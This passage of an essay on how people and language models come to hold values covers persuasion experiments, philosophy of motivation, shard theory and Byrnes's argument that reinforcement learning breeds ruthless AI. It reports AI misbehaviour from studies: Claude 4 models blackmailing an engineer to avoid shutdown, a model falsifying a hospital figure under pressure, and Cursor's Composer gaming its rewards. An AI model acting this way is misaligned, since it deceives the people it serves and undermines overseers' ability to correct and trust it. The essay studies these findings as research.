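These results called for caution, because the journal *Science* had just retracted a paper by other researchers about canvassing by the same organisation. Broockman and Kalla also could not tell which part of the conversation had worked, so Kalla and Broockman (2019) varied the parts in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*. In their first experiment, canvassers in Tennessee and California talked with three groups of voters. In the first group, voters and canvassers discussed unauthorised immigrants and told each other stories, including one about a time when someone had shown the voter compassion. The canvassers listened without judging, then corrected misconceptions and gave arguments. The second group had a shorter version of this conversation without the stories, and the third had a brief conversation about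 something else.

The table shows how far each kind of conversation moved the average voter, in standard deviations. The averages include everyone who came to the door or phone, even people who soon ended the conversation.

| Topic | Conversation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Transgender people (2016) | Stories and arguments | 0.16 |
| Unauthorised immigrants | Stories and arguments | 0.08 |
| Unauthorised immigrants | Arguments only | 0.02 (not significant) |
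| Transgender people | Stories from voters, canvassers and a video, with arguments | 0.08 |
| Transgender people | Video stories with arguments | 0.08 |
| Transgender people | Stories and arguments by phone | 0.04 |

An effect of 0.08 is small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had the conversation would be more accepting about 52 times in 100, compared with 50 if the conversation had no effect. The share of pro-immigrant policies that people strongly supported rose from 29 to 33 per cent. But the effect lasted at least four months, whereas the effects of most short attempts to reduce prejudice fade within days.

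The full conversation averaged eleven minutes and the short one five, so the extra time could explain the difference, though longer conversations did not work better in the second experiment. In *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, Kalla and Broockman (2023) later found that canvassers could drop the prompts to imagine another person's perspective without weakening the effect, as long as voters heard a story about someone in the group. *Analogic Perspective-Taking and Attitudes Toward Political Organizations*, an independent experiment about a teachers' union, found similar results when people only listened to a story.

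These voters may not have acquired a new value. Canvassers asked about compassion so that voters would have it in mind when they thought about immigrants. Most likely, some voters extended a value they already held to people they had left out. The surveys also measured what voters said, not how they later treated anyone.

### Acting on a value before grasping it

A student takes a course on classical music because she wants to learn to love it. She cannot yet hear what is good about a symphony, so that cannot be her reason for listening. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard asks how such a person can act rationally. The student would not need the course if she already valued music, but if she did not value it at all, her only reason to take it would be the credit.

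Callard answers that the student acts on a "proleptic reason", which stands in for a better reason that the student does not have yet. Part of it is a motive she already has. She might enjoy the teacher's praise, like to imagine herself as a cultured person, or promise herself chocolate if she stays awake until the last movement. The other part is her sense that these motives are not good enough and that she is missing something in the music. A student who wanted only the praise would be content once she had it.

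Alasdair MacIntyre had described a similar change in *After Virtue* (1981). An adult gives a child sweets for playing chess, and more sweets for winning. As long as the child plays only for sweets, he has reason to cheat. But he may come to enjoy the analysis and the competition for their own sake, and if he cheats then, he defeats only himself.

In both cases people begin to care before they fully understand, whereas the anthropologist understands honour without caring about it. Callard thinks that learning to value something is partly learning to see what is good about it, so she would say that the anthropologist's grasp of honour is still incomplete. This is a fair point about what outsiders miss, but the anthropologist can already predict which insults the villagers will forgive, and that ability has not made her care about honour.

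Callard's philosophical account does not explain why some people succeed and others give up. Many children take piano lessons for years and never learn to love the piano. People become strongly attached to goals they have chosen, even when persisting looks irrational. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, argue that this attachment is useful partly because it keeps people motivated when no reward is close. It might carry the student through the first dull weeks, but it would do the same for any chosen goal, such as collecting stamps.

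### Whether a learned goal can become a reward

MacIntyre's child first plays chess for sweets and later for its own sake. If the brain's only rewards are innate ones, such as food and company, the child could only ever value chess as a means to them. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) reviews the evidence on whether something neutral can become an end in itself.

His clearest example is an experiment on rats by John Parkinson and colleagues. The rats first learned that a signal came before sugar. The researchers then gave them sugar together with a chemical that made them ill, so they stopped wanting sugar. Finally, the researchers gave them a lever that produced the signal but no sugar. The rats pressed it, though they should have ignored it if they had valued the signal only because it led to sugar. The signal had gained its value from the sugar and kept that value after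 the rats stopped wanting sugar.

Another study suggests that this independence grows with distance from the original reward. Rats learned that a light came before food, and then that a tone came before the light. After the food lost its value, they stopped responding to the light but kept responding to the tone.

Children may also pick up ends from each other. In a study by Douglas Greer and Jessica Singer-Dudek, children aged three to five did not try harder on a task when they received a plastic disc for correct answers. After watching other children receive discs, they worked harder for discs themselves. Rigoli considers this the best evidence that people can adopt an end by watching others pursue it, because the discs had never come with any other reward. But a small child who sees others get something may mainly want the same treatment, which would be a social motive the child already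 had.

Rigoli is more doubtful that telling people what to pursue can give them a new end, since they may pursue it for approval. Researchers also have not tested whether abstract ideas such as generosity can become ends by the same process as the rats' signal. Rigoli speculates that someone praised for going to services, wearing traditional clothes and obeying his parents might generalise and begin to value tradition itself.

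*Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* emphasizes the goals that people set. People can treat a new outcome as a reward just because it serves their current goal, and experiments suggest that this involves the same deep brain circuits as other rewards. But a volunteer who adopts an experimenter's goal for an hour may only want to do well at the task, without caring about the goal itself.

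Juechems and Summerfield's idea of setpoints shows what a lasting goal of this kind could do. In their account, the reward from an action is:

r = d(before) − d(after)

Here d is a person's combined distance from all her setpoints. Juechems and Summerfield mention that a hamburger is worth less to a committed vegetarian. Suppose a woman is 3 units short of being full. Before she becomes a vegetarian, a burger that fills her is worth 3 − 0 = 3, and a lentil stew that leaves her 1 unit short is worth 3 − 1 = 2, so she picks the burger. Later she has a second setpoint for how she treats animals, and eating the burger would put her 4 units away from it. The burger is now worth 3 − 4 = −1, while the stew is still worth 2. She knows as much about how burgers taste as before, but they are worth less to her because of the new setpoint. The formula does not explain how she acquired the new setpoint.

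### Whether understanding is ever enough

In most of the successful cases, the new value was connected to something the person already cared about. The law students and the members of invented groups wanted to belong to a team or win with one, while Carol's listeners and the voters felt sympathy. A wish to be consistent is a less certain motive, since the effect of choosing appears in toddlers and in people who cannot remember their choice. Similarly, in an experiment that Rigoli describes, reading about someone who wanted to earn money made people pursue money more, but only if they already cared about it. A later analysis of many such studies found the evidence inconclusive.

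The idea that new values grow out of earlier concerns is hard to refute, because we can always suppose that some earlier concern was at work. In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel objects that although we can say of anyone who acts that she wanted to, her desire may be the result of seeing a reason and not the source of it. A woman who realises that she will have a toothache next month may book a dentist now, though nothing hurts and she feels no craving to go. Nagel thinks the realisation itself can move her, and that concern for others can work in the same way once a person fully recognises that other people are as real as she is.

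Michael Smith adds an argument from ordinary changes of mind in *The Moral Problem* (1994). Suppose a decent person intends to vote for one party, and someone convinces her that doing so would be wrong. Her motivation usually changes along with her judgment. If this change came from a general desire to do whatever is right, she would care about the people affected only because morality requires it. Smith thinks good people care about them directly. His critics reply that a general desire to do right is often admirable, for example in someone whose sympathy has run out.

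Some evidence supports this rationalist view. In 2020 Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer published an experiment on students in four large philosophy classes. Some students read an article on the ethics of eating meat and discussed it for 50 minutes, while others did the same with an article on charitable giving. The researchers then checked campus restaurant receipts for 495 of them. Among those who had studied meat, the share of larger purchases that contained meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent. In the other group it stayed at 52 per cent. The students who studied meat changed what they bought, whereas the voters who heard only arguments did not even change their survey answers. The students had more time and may have been readier to listen. But they could also watch a video on the subject, and most of them presumably already disliked animal suffering, so the argument may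 have worked by directing their sympathy.

Another experiment in Rigoli's review comes closer to showing the effect of understanding alone. Participants chose between a small sum of money soon and a larger sum later, first for themselves and then on behalf of another person, whose preferences they learned from feedback. When they chose for themselves again, their own preferences had moved towards the other person's. Learning to predict another person's preferences seems to have been enough to shift the participants' own. But they also learned from the feedback when they were right, which may have rewarded them for choosing as the other person would. Patience about money is also very different from a moral value.

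The philosopher Jeanette Kennett argues that some autistic people who find it hard to read others' feelings still develop strong moral commitments by reasoning about what is fair and consistent. Psychopaths, who can often read others well but have little concern for them, do not. Kennett concludes that a concern to act on reasons matters more for morality than empathy does. Critics point out that autistic people usually do feel distress when they recognise that someone is suffering. Victoria McGeer suggests that their moral commitment may also draw on a strong need for order, which would again be something they already cared about.

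Many rationalists make a narrower claim than "understanding is enough". Christine Korsgaard holds that reasons move people insofar as they are rational, so someone who sees a reason and is not moved by it is failing to be rational and is not a counterexample to her view. This view is compatible with the con artist's behavior, because he understands the value of loyalty very well but has never accepted that it gives him a reason to do anything. Rationalists of this kind can therefore accept that people may know a value without caring about it.

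They and their opponents disagree about whether argument alone could get the con artist to accept such a reason. To settle this, researchers would have to see whether good arguments change the conduct of people who lack sympathy and have little wish to belong. Psychopathic offenders come closest to this description. The programme that left some of them better at faking empathy is a poor test, because it tried to teach them feelings. A fairer test would give them a long course of argument about what they owe other people, then record how they behave when they have nothing to gain by seeming reformed.

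## Do brains make a good analogy for artificial neural networks?

To test whether argument alone can change a person who lacks sympathy, researchers would need willing prisoners, several years and a way to watch them without their knowing. With a language model, they control all of the training, and in May 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published an experiment of roughly this kind. What the experiment implies about people, and what EVR and the psychopaths imply about machines, depends on how alike human and machine learners are.

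### How a language model is made

Engineers start with a network whose weights are random and train it end to end to predict text, which they cut into short pieces called tokens. At each position the network gives some probability p to the token that actually comes next. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss:

loss = −log₂ p

If the network gives "mat" a probability of 0.25 after "the cat sat on the", the loss is 2 bits. If more training raises the probability to 0.5, the loss falls to 1 bit. By training on an enormous amount of text, the network learns grammar, facts, and the ways people argue, apologise and lie, because all of these help it predict what someone will write next. Engineers call this stage pretraining.

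In the next stage, fine-tuning, developers train the network further on example conversations in which an assistant answers well. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model writes whole answers and a scoring system rates each one. The score may come from a second network that predicts which answers people would prefer, or from a program that checks whether a sum is right. Training then makes the tokens in high-scoring answers more likely. RLHF Book's *The Rise of Reasoning Models* cites a 2016 comparison by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, in which prediction is the cake, learning from labelled examples is the icing and reinforcement learning is the cherry on top. For models that work as agents, reinforcement learning may now use a much larger share of the computing.

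Once people start using a language model, no part of it computes a reward. The man who loves prinsesstårta gets a signal from his brainstem at every bite, but the model gets nothing comparable when it gives a good answer. Whatever inclines it towards good answers is already in its weights.

| | Human brain | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Source of motivation | Innate reactions, which learning links to ideas (in Byrnes's theory) | Patterns of goal-directed behaviour in human text, which later training strengthens or weakens |
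| Reward signal | Comes from inside the brain throughout life | Comes from outside software, during reinforcement learning only |
| What is learned | Knowledge, skills, and the links between ideas and reactions | Nearly everything, in one set of weights |
| What is innate | Reward circuits, reflexes, learning rules and large-scale wiring | Nothing by inheritance; engineers choose the layout and the learning rule |

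Neither column contains a goal module. Engineers can swap one scoring program for another during training, but a program that checks sums contains no knowledge of the world, and it is not part of the model people use.

### Values learned within a lifetime

MIRI's example of contraception compares AI training to evolution. In 2022 the AI safety researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope argued that childhood is a better comparison. Evolution produced the learning process through which people come to love a particular sister or dog within their lifetimes. AXRP (2023), a podcast that interviewed Pope, describes their "shard theory" as a perspective on what AI training has in common with human learning.

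The theory starts, like Byrnes's, with innate reward circuits and a cortex that has not yet learned anything. In *Shard Theory, an overview*, a newborn moves more or less at random until a lollipop lands on his tongue. The sugar sets off his reward circuits, which strengthen whatever his brain was doing just before. Turner and Pope's own example is a baby who likes juice. *Shard theory is it true for humans* explains how the baby learns first to grab the pouch, then to move around to find it, and then to work out where it might be.

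Each such episode leaves a "shard", an influence on decisions that becomes active in particular situations. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, applies this to friendship. A woman sees her friend smile, and her reward circuits respond. The thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit or tell a joke, become more likely in similar situations. Turner and Pope compare a decision to an auction in which the active shards bid for different plans. If the friend has just sent a message, the friendship shard may win and the woman goes out. On an evening when nothing reminds her of the friend, she may stay at home.

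On this theory, the woman ends up valuing her friend, and the reward signal was only how she learned to. Most people would refuse a drug that gave them the same signal if taking it meant a friend would die. If networks learn the same way, a network rewarded for honest answers might come to care about honesty and not about the reward.

The brain resembles a language model in that both start without knowledge, learn a great deal by prediction, and then have some of their behaviour strengthened by reward. Turner and Pope add that people who care about others actually exist, so there must be some true account of how they came to care, which we can't assume for an imagined machine. Critics reply that people often treat those with much less power badly, as they treat animals, so human kindness may not survive in a very powerful AI. Supporters answer that some people do care about animals, and that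 researchers could look for whatever produced that concern. It might also work in a more powerful AI, just as the principles that keep birds in the air also work for aeroplanes, which can lift far more.

*Shard theory is it true for humans* argues that the theory leaves out top-down influences on learning, which may make values less tied to the situations in which people were rewarded. The girl in Carruthers's example begins to find a fish repellent because she believes her people forbid it, without any reward or punishment. This objection may help the analogy with language models as much as it harms shard theory. If people absorb many values from what others say, as Beren Millidge thinks, they learn them from something closer to a model's training text than rewards are.

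### Byrnes's argument from imitation

Byrnes agrees with much of this account of the brain but expects something far worse from AI. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), his dialogue with an invented optimist, is about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. He concedes that ruthlessness would be strange to expect from a mind picked at random. But he argues that an AI that could run an innovative company for years would not be choosing its actions at random. There must be some explanation of how it finds actions that work, and he thinks only two are realistic.

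One is what he calls consequentialism, in which the AI wants certain outcomes and searches for actions that bring them about. Reinforcement learning and planning algorithms do this, pursuing a high score by any means available. If a programmer penalises lying, the AI learns to avoid lies that the programmer can detect. People also search for ways to get what they want, but evolution gave them social instincts that make them care about others. Byrnes thinks nobody yet knows how to write a reward function that does the same, and that a powerful agent without such instincts would be a ruthless sociopath by default. Like the con artist, it could understand its victims' values in detail and still treat the victims as tools.

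The other explanation is imitation. An AI learns to predict what a skilled person would do next and then does the same thing. Byrnes thinks language models get their abilities almost entirely this way, and that brains cannot. When a woman predicts her brother's next word, she predicts a sound. To say the word herself, she must send commands to her larynx, and nothing automatically turns that prediction into those commands. She may also think he is talking nonsense and not want to repeat it. Children do copy adults, but selectively, and usually with some motive such as approval.

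The anthropologist can predict what a villager will say about an insult without feeling any inclination to say it herself. For a network that has only been pretrained, predicting the villager's words and producing them are the same operation. It uses its knowledge of honour to speak honourably when the text includes a villager, and its knowledge of fraud to deceive when the text includes a con artist. This makes it hard to classify the network as either merely knowing about a value or caring about it.

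Byrnes expects imitators to be mostly decent, because the people they imitate mostly are. He is still pessimistic about superintelligence, because he thinks one of two things must happen. If language models keep relying on imitation, they will never get far beyond human knowledge, and someone will eventually build a different AI that does. If someone takes language models that far, it will be by making them consequentialists. He expects ruthlessness in both cases, unless researchers solve the technical problem first.

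### How much a little reinforcement learning can change

The amount of information each training stage supplies gives fairly solid support to the claim that models learn mostly by imitation. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* stresses that pretraining gives the model something to learn from at every token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token could supply up to about 17 bits, so a text of 10,000 tokens could supply up to about 170,000. In reinforcement learning, an answer of the same length that a program marks only right or wrong supplies at most one bit.

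In July 2026 Byrnes illustrated the point with invented numbers. Suppose a network with random weights would solve a task once in 10¹⁰⁰ tries. After pretraining it succeeds once in 1,000 tries, and after reinforcement learning nine times in ten. Pretraining has doubled the chance of success about 322 times, and reinforcement learning about 10 times. Some experiments suggest the same. According to *Some Interesting Papers on RLVR*, a digest of research on this kind of training, the trained models gave correct answers more often, but when each model had about 1,000 tries, the original models solved more problems at least once. Byrnes warns that such experiments used open models that are now out of date.

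In *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), Millidge explains how so few bits of feedback can have such a large effect. Most of what a model learns from predicting text is irrelevant to any given task, while the single bit at the end of an answer indicates only whether the task succeeded. He thinks reinforcement learning moves the weights a short distance in a very precise direction, and that this works only if the model can already succeed occasionally. He adds that a small change in a large network's weights can change its behaviour a great deal.

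This is a problem for anyone who finds Byrnes's numbers reassuring about language models. Suppose a pretrained model would cheat on a test once in 1,000 tries. The same ten doublings would make it cheat nine times in ten, although nearly everything it knows would still come from human text. Some of Byrnes's readers have objected that goals may take very little information to specify, and he largely accepts this. He thinks reinforcement learning dilutes the decency a model gets from imitating people, and that nobody knows how fast.

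In another reply, a comment on the February dialogue, Levoso accepts that future models will pursue outcomes but denies that they must be ruthless. He suggests that a model that began by imitating people might pursue human-like goals even after a lot of reinforcement learning. People are consequentialists with social instincts, and a model might copy both traits. Byrnes answers with a thought experiment in which millions of language models spend the equivalent of thousands of years in a sealed simulated world. To make progress, they would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. Byrnes thinks the only test that works is whether an idea helps to achieve something, and that over the centuries this test would replace what the models had learned from people. He may be right about thousands of years, but the thought experiment is weak evidence about a model that has just finished training.

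### Whether language models can invent

Byrnes's argument also depends on his doubt that imitators can go far beyond human knowledge. Mathematics is a good place to test this, because a computer can verify a proof no matter who wrote it. In August 2026, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* could still sort most AI results in mathematics into two groups: counterexamples to statements people had been trying to prove, such as the Jacobian conjecture, and applications of known techniques to problems where experts had not thought of using them.

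That description was soon out of date. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best answer to certain hard problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. In August Schneier on Security had mentioned an attempt by Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years, and a proof found with AI followed in November.

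These proofs are strong evidence against the idea that language models can only rearrange what people have already done, but they do not refute Byrnes's narrower claim about open-ended progress over centuries. The models started from a vast body of human mathematics and could use a proof checker to confirm when they had succeeded. Byrnes expects language models to do best where both are available, and the sealed world would provide neither new human ideas nor a ready-made test of success.

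The proofs do make his second possibility more pressing. If models are surpassing human mathematics partly through reinforcement learning, by his argument they should also be growing more ruthless, unless Levoso is right that human-like motives can survive.

### Choosing goals in a game

If a language model copies human motives along with human words, it should choose goals roughly as people do. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared 175 people with five models in an alchemy game with six potions. On every turn, the player chose a potion to brew, guessed its recipe, which was an ordered sequence of two or four ingredients, and saw whether the guess was right. After a short practice, players had 144 turns to choose potions freely, followed by a surprise test on all the recipes. People earned nothing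 extra for learning the recipes, so any exploring they did was largely for its own sake.

People typically worked out one recipe after another and then practised them in rotation. They guessed correctly on 40 per cent of their turns and on 64 per cent of the test questions about those potions. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B were right more often than people during the game but did worse on the test, because they tended to find one recipe that worked and keep repeating it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did badly throughout the standard version.

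The researchers measured how widely each player spread their choices with a quantity called entropy:

H = −Σ p ln p

In this formula, p is the share of turns on which the player chose a given potion, and Σ means summing over all six potions. A player who always brewed the same potion would score 0, and one who chose all six equally often would score about 1.79. People averaged 1.67. Most of the models scored lower, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which otherwise behaved most like a person. Telling the models to act as student participants made little difference. Even Centaur, which its developers had trained on the results of psychology experiments, did not choose as people did.

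People seem to have a motive to explore that most of these models did not learn from text. But Gemini's results suggest that the difference is not inevitable. Its test scores were nearly perfect, and it was about as likely as people to choose the easier potions. The models are more than a year old, and GPT-5 ran with very little reasoning. Molinaro and colleagues count the lack of variety between runs of the same model as another difference from people, but fifty runs of one model are more like one person playing fifty times than fifty people. Choosing potions is also very different from caring about someone's welfare, so the study tests the analogy better for curiosity than for morality.

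### Teaching a model reasons

Anthropic's experiment is closer to moral motivation. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) started from a failure in the company's Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down when working as agents in invented scenarios. In one sample, the model wrote in its reasoning that its plan might count as blackmail. It went ahead because its goal seemed more important, so it was not simply unaware that blackmail is wrong.

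The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples, then measured how often it took the harmful action in three kinds of tempting scenario involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Training examples | Amount of text (tokens) | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the assistant resists temptation | 30 million | 15% |
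| The same, but the assistant also reasons about its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations in which a user has an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice conversations worked as well as the largest set of test-like examples and used about a twenty-eighth as much text, although the model never faced a temptation itself in them. They also led to better results on a broader audit of misbehaviour. Much of the benefit came from the quality of the reasoning. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why, the rate of harmful actions rose to 19 per cent.

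Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about admirable AIs. Training on a large set of these cut the rate of blackmail in one test from 65 to 19 per cent, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. But that reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, so the result does not show that the improvement would survive rewards that encourage cheating, and the researchers do not claim that it would.

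This looks like the students who bought less meat after discussing the ethics of eating it, but the mechanism may be quite different. An argument has to persuade a student, whereas fine-tuning changes the network's weights directly. If a model learns to predict an assistant who gives good reasons for refusing to harm people, it may also learn to predict that the assistant will refuse. Similarly, the researchers think earlier safety training had not covered agents, so the model fell back on what it had learned from pretraining, where stories about AIs often end badly. In one scenario, Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a different name.

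Another result resembles Levy's objection that the prisoners may have reported what other people think is wrong without believing it. After training on the constitution, models answered differently when the researchers asked what Claude believes than when they asked "what do you think?" The gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that never blackmailed anyone in these tests. A model's answers about Claude's values are therefore weak evidence of what will guide its own conduct, though models that scored higher on open-ended questions about values did tend to blackmail less.

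### Whether networks can know without caring, and how often they do

The human cases support quite strongly the conclusion that a system with no separate place for its goals need not care about every value it understands well. The brain has no such place, yet G.K. could explain why a life matters more than money and seems to have cared very little about anyone's life. This counts against the argument that a trained network must care about the values it understands because it has no goal module. The objection holds even if brains and networks learn in very different ways, because the argument relies on a rule that was supposed to apply to both.

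Human beings are a poor guide to how often networks know without caring. People share most of their innate circuits, and those circuits make concern for others common. Networks inherit no such circuits, and companies train them differently, so researchers cannot use the proportion of people who are psychopaths to estimate the proportion of models that will ignore what they know. They have to test the models. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the gap between judgment and conduct widens sharply when models act as agents, and that models that score well on tests of moral judgment can still act destructively under pressure.

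In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) measured this gap by comparing each model's choices with its own judgment. One of the 248 scenarios concerns Dana, who works in a hospital office. The average wait in the emergency room was 38 minutes, but a bonus that pays for three jobs, including hers, depends on a figure below 30. The model first read about Dana in the third person and said what she should do. In a separate conversation, it played Dana and had to pick an option. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, judged that Dana should report 38 minutes, but when it played Dana, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

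Across the scenarios that passed the study's screening, this model took the action it had judged wrong about 20% of the time, and did so more often with the pressure than without it. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a similar gap. The test detected no gap in three other models. One of these, Tulu 3, began from the same pretrained weights as the Llama model and differed only in its later training. This is good evidence that a comparatively small amount of training can determine whether a model acts on its own judgments of right and wrong.

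The models had to choose an action by answering with a single letter but could reason before they judged, so part of the gap between their judgments and actions may come from acting without reasoning first. When the two models with a gap reasoned about the stakes before acting, they moved back towards their own judgments. This makes them look more like the villager who needs a steadier nerve than the anthropologist. But reasoning did not always make the models kinder. In separate scenarios where following a written approval rule would harm someone who was not present, reasoning moved OLMo-3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B towards following the rule.

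## Lifelong learning in brains and fixed weights in language models

After OLMo-3-7B-Instruct played Dana and entered a false waiting time, it began its next conversation with the same weights. A real clerk would have learned from the choice. She might have received her bonus and found it easier to lie the next month, or an auditor might have caught her and put her off lying for good.

### What reward does in a brain and in a model

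Throughout a person's life, reward signals in the brain train future behaviour through the prediction error and energise present behaviour. For example, a good cup of coffee makes a woman more likely to return to the café, and seeing its lights makes her walk faster. The energising effect is why rats without dopamine stopped seeking food they still enjoyed.

In a language model, reward does only the first job, and only during training. Developers usually freeze the weights once the model is in use, so neither praise nor failure changes them.

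The model's context, the text it can currently read, does change during use. If a user corrects a mistake, the model can use the correction for the rest of the conversation. But the improvement disappears once the correction is no longer in the context (*Different Feedback, Different Updates*, 2026).

### Notes, and a model that retrains on its users

In October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* still described deployed language models as "largely static". Many products work around this by storing notes outside the weights and adding them to the context when they seem relevant.

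Some systems also revise the notes. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced a process called "dreaming", which reviews an agent's past sessions, looks for recurring mistakes and shared preferences, and reorganises the stored memories. Developers can check the changes before they take effect. Harvey, which uses the agents for legal work, reported that completion rates rose about sixfold in its tests. Such notes let an agent follow advice from earlier sessions without any change to the model's weights.

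The company behind the coding tool Cursor has retrained its Composer model on users' reactions. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in which they collect billions of tokens from people using the model, convert the users' reactions into rewards, adjust all the weights, test the new version and release it. In a comparison with real users, the model's edits survived in people's code 2.28 per cent more often after this training, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent. Each version's weights stay frozen until the next version replaces it, so the model learns in batches, whereas a brain learns from moment to moment.

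Composer also learned two ways to game its rewards. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model sent an invalid command, so Composer learned to avoid penalties by sending one whenever it was likely to fail. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it did not write. The engineers noticed that it was editing less and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues think that live training gives a model more ways to cheat, but that real users expose the cheating faster than a benchmark does.

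### What stands in the way of continual learning

Continual learning is a system's ability to keep improving throughout its use. The best-known obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new damages a network's existing abilities. *Delta N-gram* (2026) reports how much this depends on where the new information is stored. In an earlier comparison by the same researchers, adding knowledge through small sets of extra weights called adapters shifted the model's internal handling of general mathematics text by 64 to 97 per cent on their measure. Writing the knowledge only into a separate memory table produced a shift of 26 per cent, which did not grow as tasks accumulated.

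*What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that large pretrained networks suffer far less from forgetting than the small ones researchers once studied. Otherwise, the usual sequence of pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning would not work. According to the essay, making one lesson help with the next is harder than preventing forgetting. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts picks up a new one faster, but nobody has a general method for carrying what a model works out in one context into its later tasks. Frequent updates are also expensive, especially if every user needs a different version of the model.

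The lesson in a piece of feedback is also often unclear. A user who replies "too long" may want just this email shorter, or every email shorter, or may just be in a hurry. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* notes that some replies give no reliable basis for a lasting change.

Rich Sutton, who helped to found the field of reinforcement learning, finds it strange to separate training from use. "All learning is continual," he says in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, and according to the company's summary, he considers forgetting "totally curable". Some recent experiments are encouraging. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes a model with 27 billion weights that used its own graded answers to edit the weights behind its errors, and its accuracy on new problems rose by 6.6 points. Smaller models in one family either made no edit or made edits that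 damaged them. These experiments depended on graded answers, which a conversation about someone's marriage does not provide.

### Whether imitation can teach a model to learn

Steven Byrnes argued in 2026 that a model cannot acquire the ability to keep learning by imitating something that has it. Suppose a program learns the video game Breakout from scratch, changing its weights over a million steps. Engineers train a second network to predict the program's moves at every stage, then freeze the second network's weights. Byrnes expects this network to play about as well as the program did at any of those stages. If both play ten million more moves, he expects only the program to keep improving.

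This is because the frozen network would have to reproduce, using only its temporary activity, what the program achieved by changing its weights millions of times. An ideal learner with unlimited computing power could work out the program's learning rule and run it, but Byrnes thinks a real network cannot. By the same reasoning, a language model can imitate a man called Joe as he is today, and as he is after a month of studying introductory mathematics, but not the process that changed him.

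Byrnes proposes a test that nobody had run when he described it. Engineers would train a model on text with all linear algebra removed, then put several linear algebra textbooks in its context. He predicts that the model would fail questions that go beyond the books. Eigenvectors make sense only to someone who already understands matrices, and the model would have to rebuild that understanding for each token it produced.

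Some readers replied that a model can write as it thinks. Each token it writes becomes input for the next pass through the network, so a long chain of reasoning allows many more steps than a single pass. The model could write itself an explanation of matrices and then use it to tackle eigenvectors. Byrnes answers that this only makes the textbook longer, because the model still has to make sense of it with the same fixed weights. One critic conceded that current models are bad at this kind of learning, but thought reinforcement learning on long tasks could teach them to write notes they can build on.

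Others have suggested turning what a model works out in context into new training data. Byrnes replies that the learning would come from a program that changes the weights, so his narrow claim would stand. He also expects such schemes to fail, because he thinks a closed group of language models cannot invent useful concepts and get them into their own weights. His doubts about what models can do with fixed weights have looked weaker since the autumn of 2026. If the model that proved the Unique Games Conjecture ran on fixed weights, as deployed models usually do, then a model can produce new ideas by working for a very long time without changing its weights.

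If Byrnes's narrow claim is right, imitation could give a model the values people hold but not the process by which they come to hold them. A frozen model might speak convincingly as MacIntyre's chess player, both when he plays for sweets and when he loves the game, but it could not come to love the game through years of play, as he does.

### Henry Molaison

*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi et al., 2026) compares language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but cannot form new ones. The most famous patient was Henry Molaison, known to scientists as H.M. until his death in 2008. In 1953, when Molaison was 27, the surgeon William Scoville tried to cure his epilepsy by removing much of the hippocampus and most of the amygdala on both sides of his brain. Molaison could still hold a conversation, and his intelligence was above average, but he formed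 almost no new conscious memories in his remaining 55 years.

He still cared about people and things. He liked crosswords and jokes, and was polite and patient with the researchers who tested him, though he did not remember having met them. He told them he hoped what they learned from him would help other people. The psychologist Brenda Milner and her colleagues reported that he asked when a favourite uncle would visit, and grieved again each time he heard that the uncle had died.

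His grief is the best evidence. His affection for his uncle dated from before the operation and still moved him, although he had no memory of hearing the news before. This suggests that a person can care about something at a given moment without being able to form new conscious memories. His remark about helping others is weaker evidence, because he tended to repeat himself and it may have become a stock phrase.

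However, Molaison could still learn some things. Over three days he became much better at tracing a star seen only in a mirror, though the task seemed new to him each day. His hypothalamus and dopamine neurons were also intact, so rewards could still energise his actions. Some bodily signals seem to have affected him less than they affect other people. In 1985 Nancy Hebben, Suzanne Corkin and colleagues reported that his hunger ratings hardly changed after a meal, and that he once started a second dinner soon after finishing the first. He may have forgotten the first dinner, but most people would have felt full. The loss of his amygdala could explain this, so his case also doesn't show what amnesia alone does to motivation.

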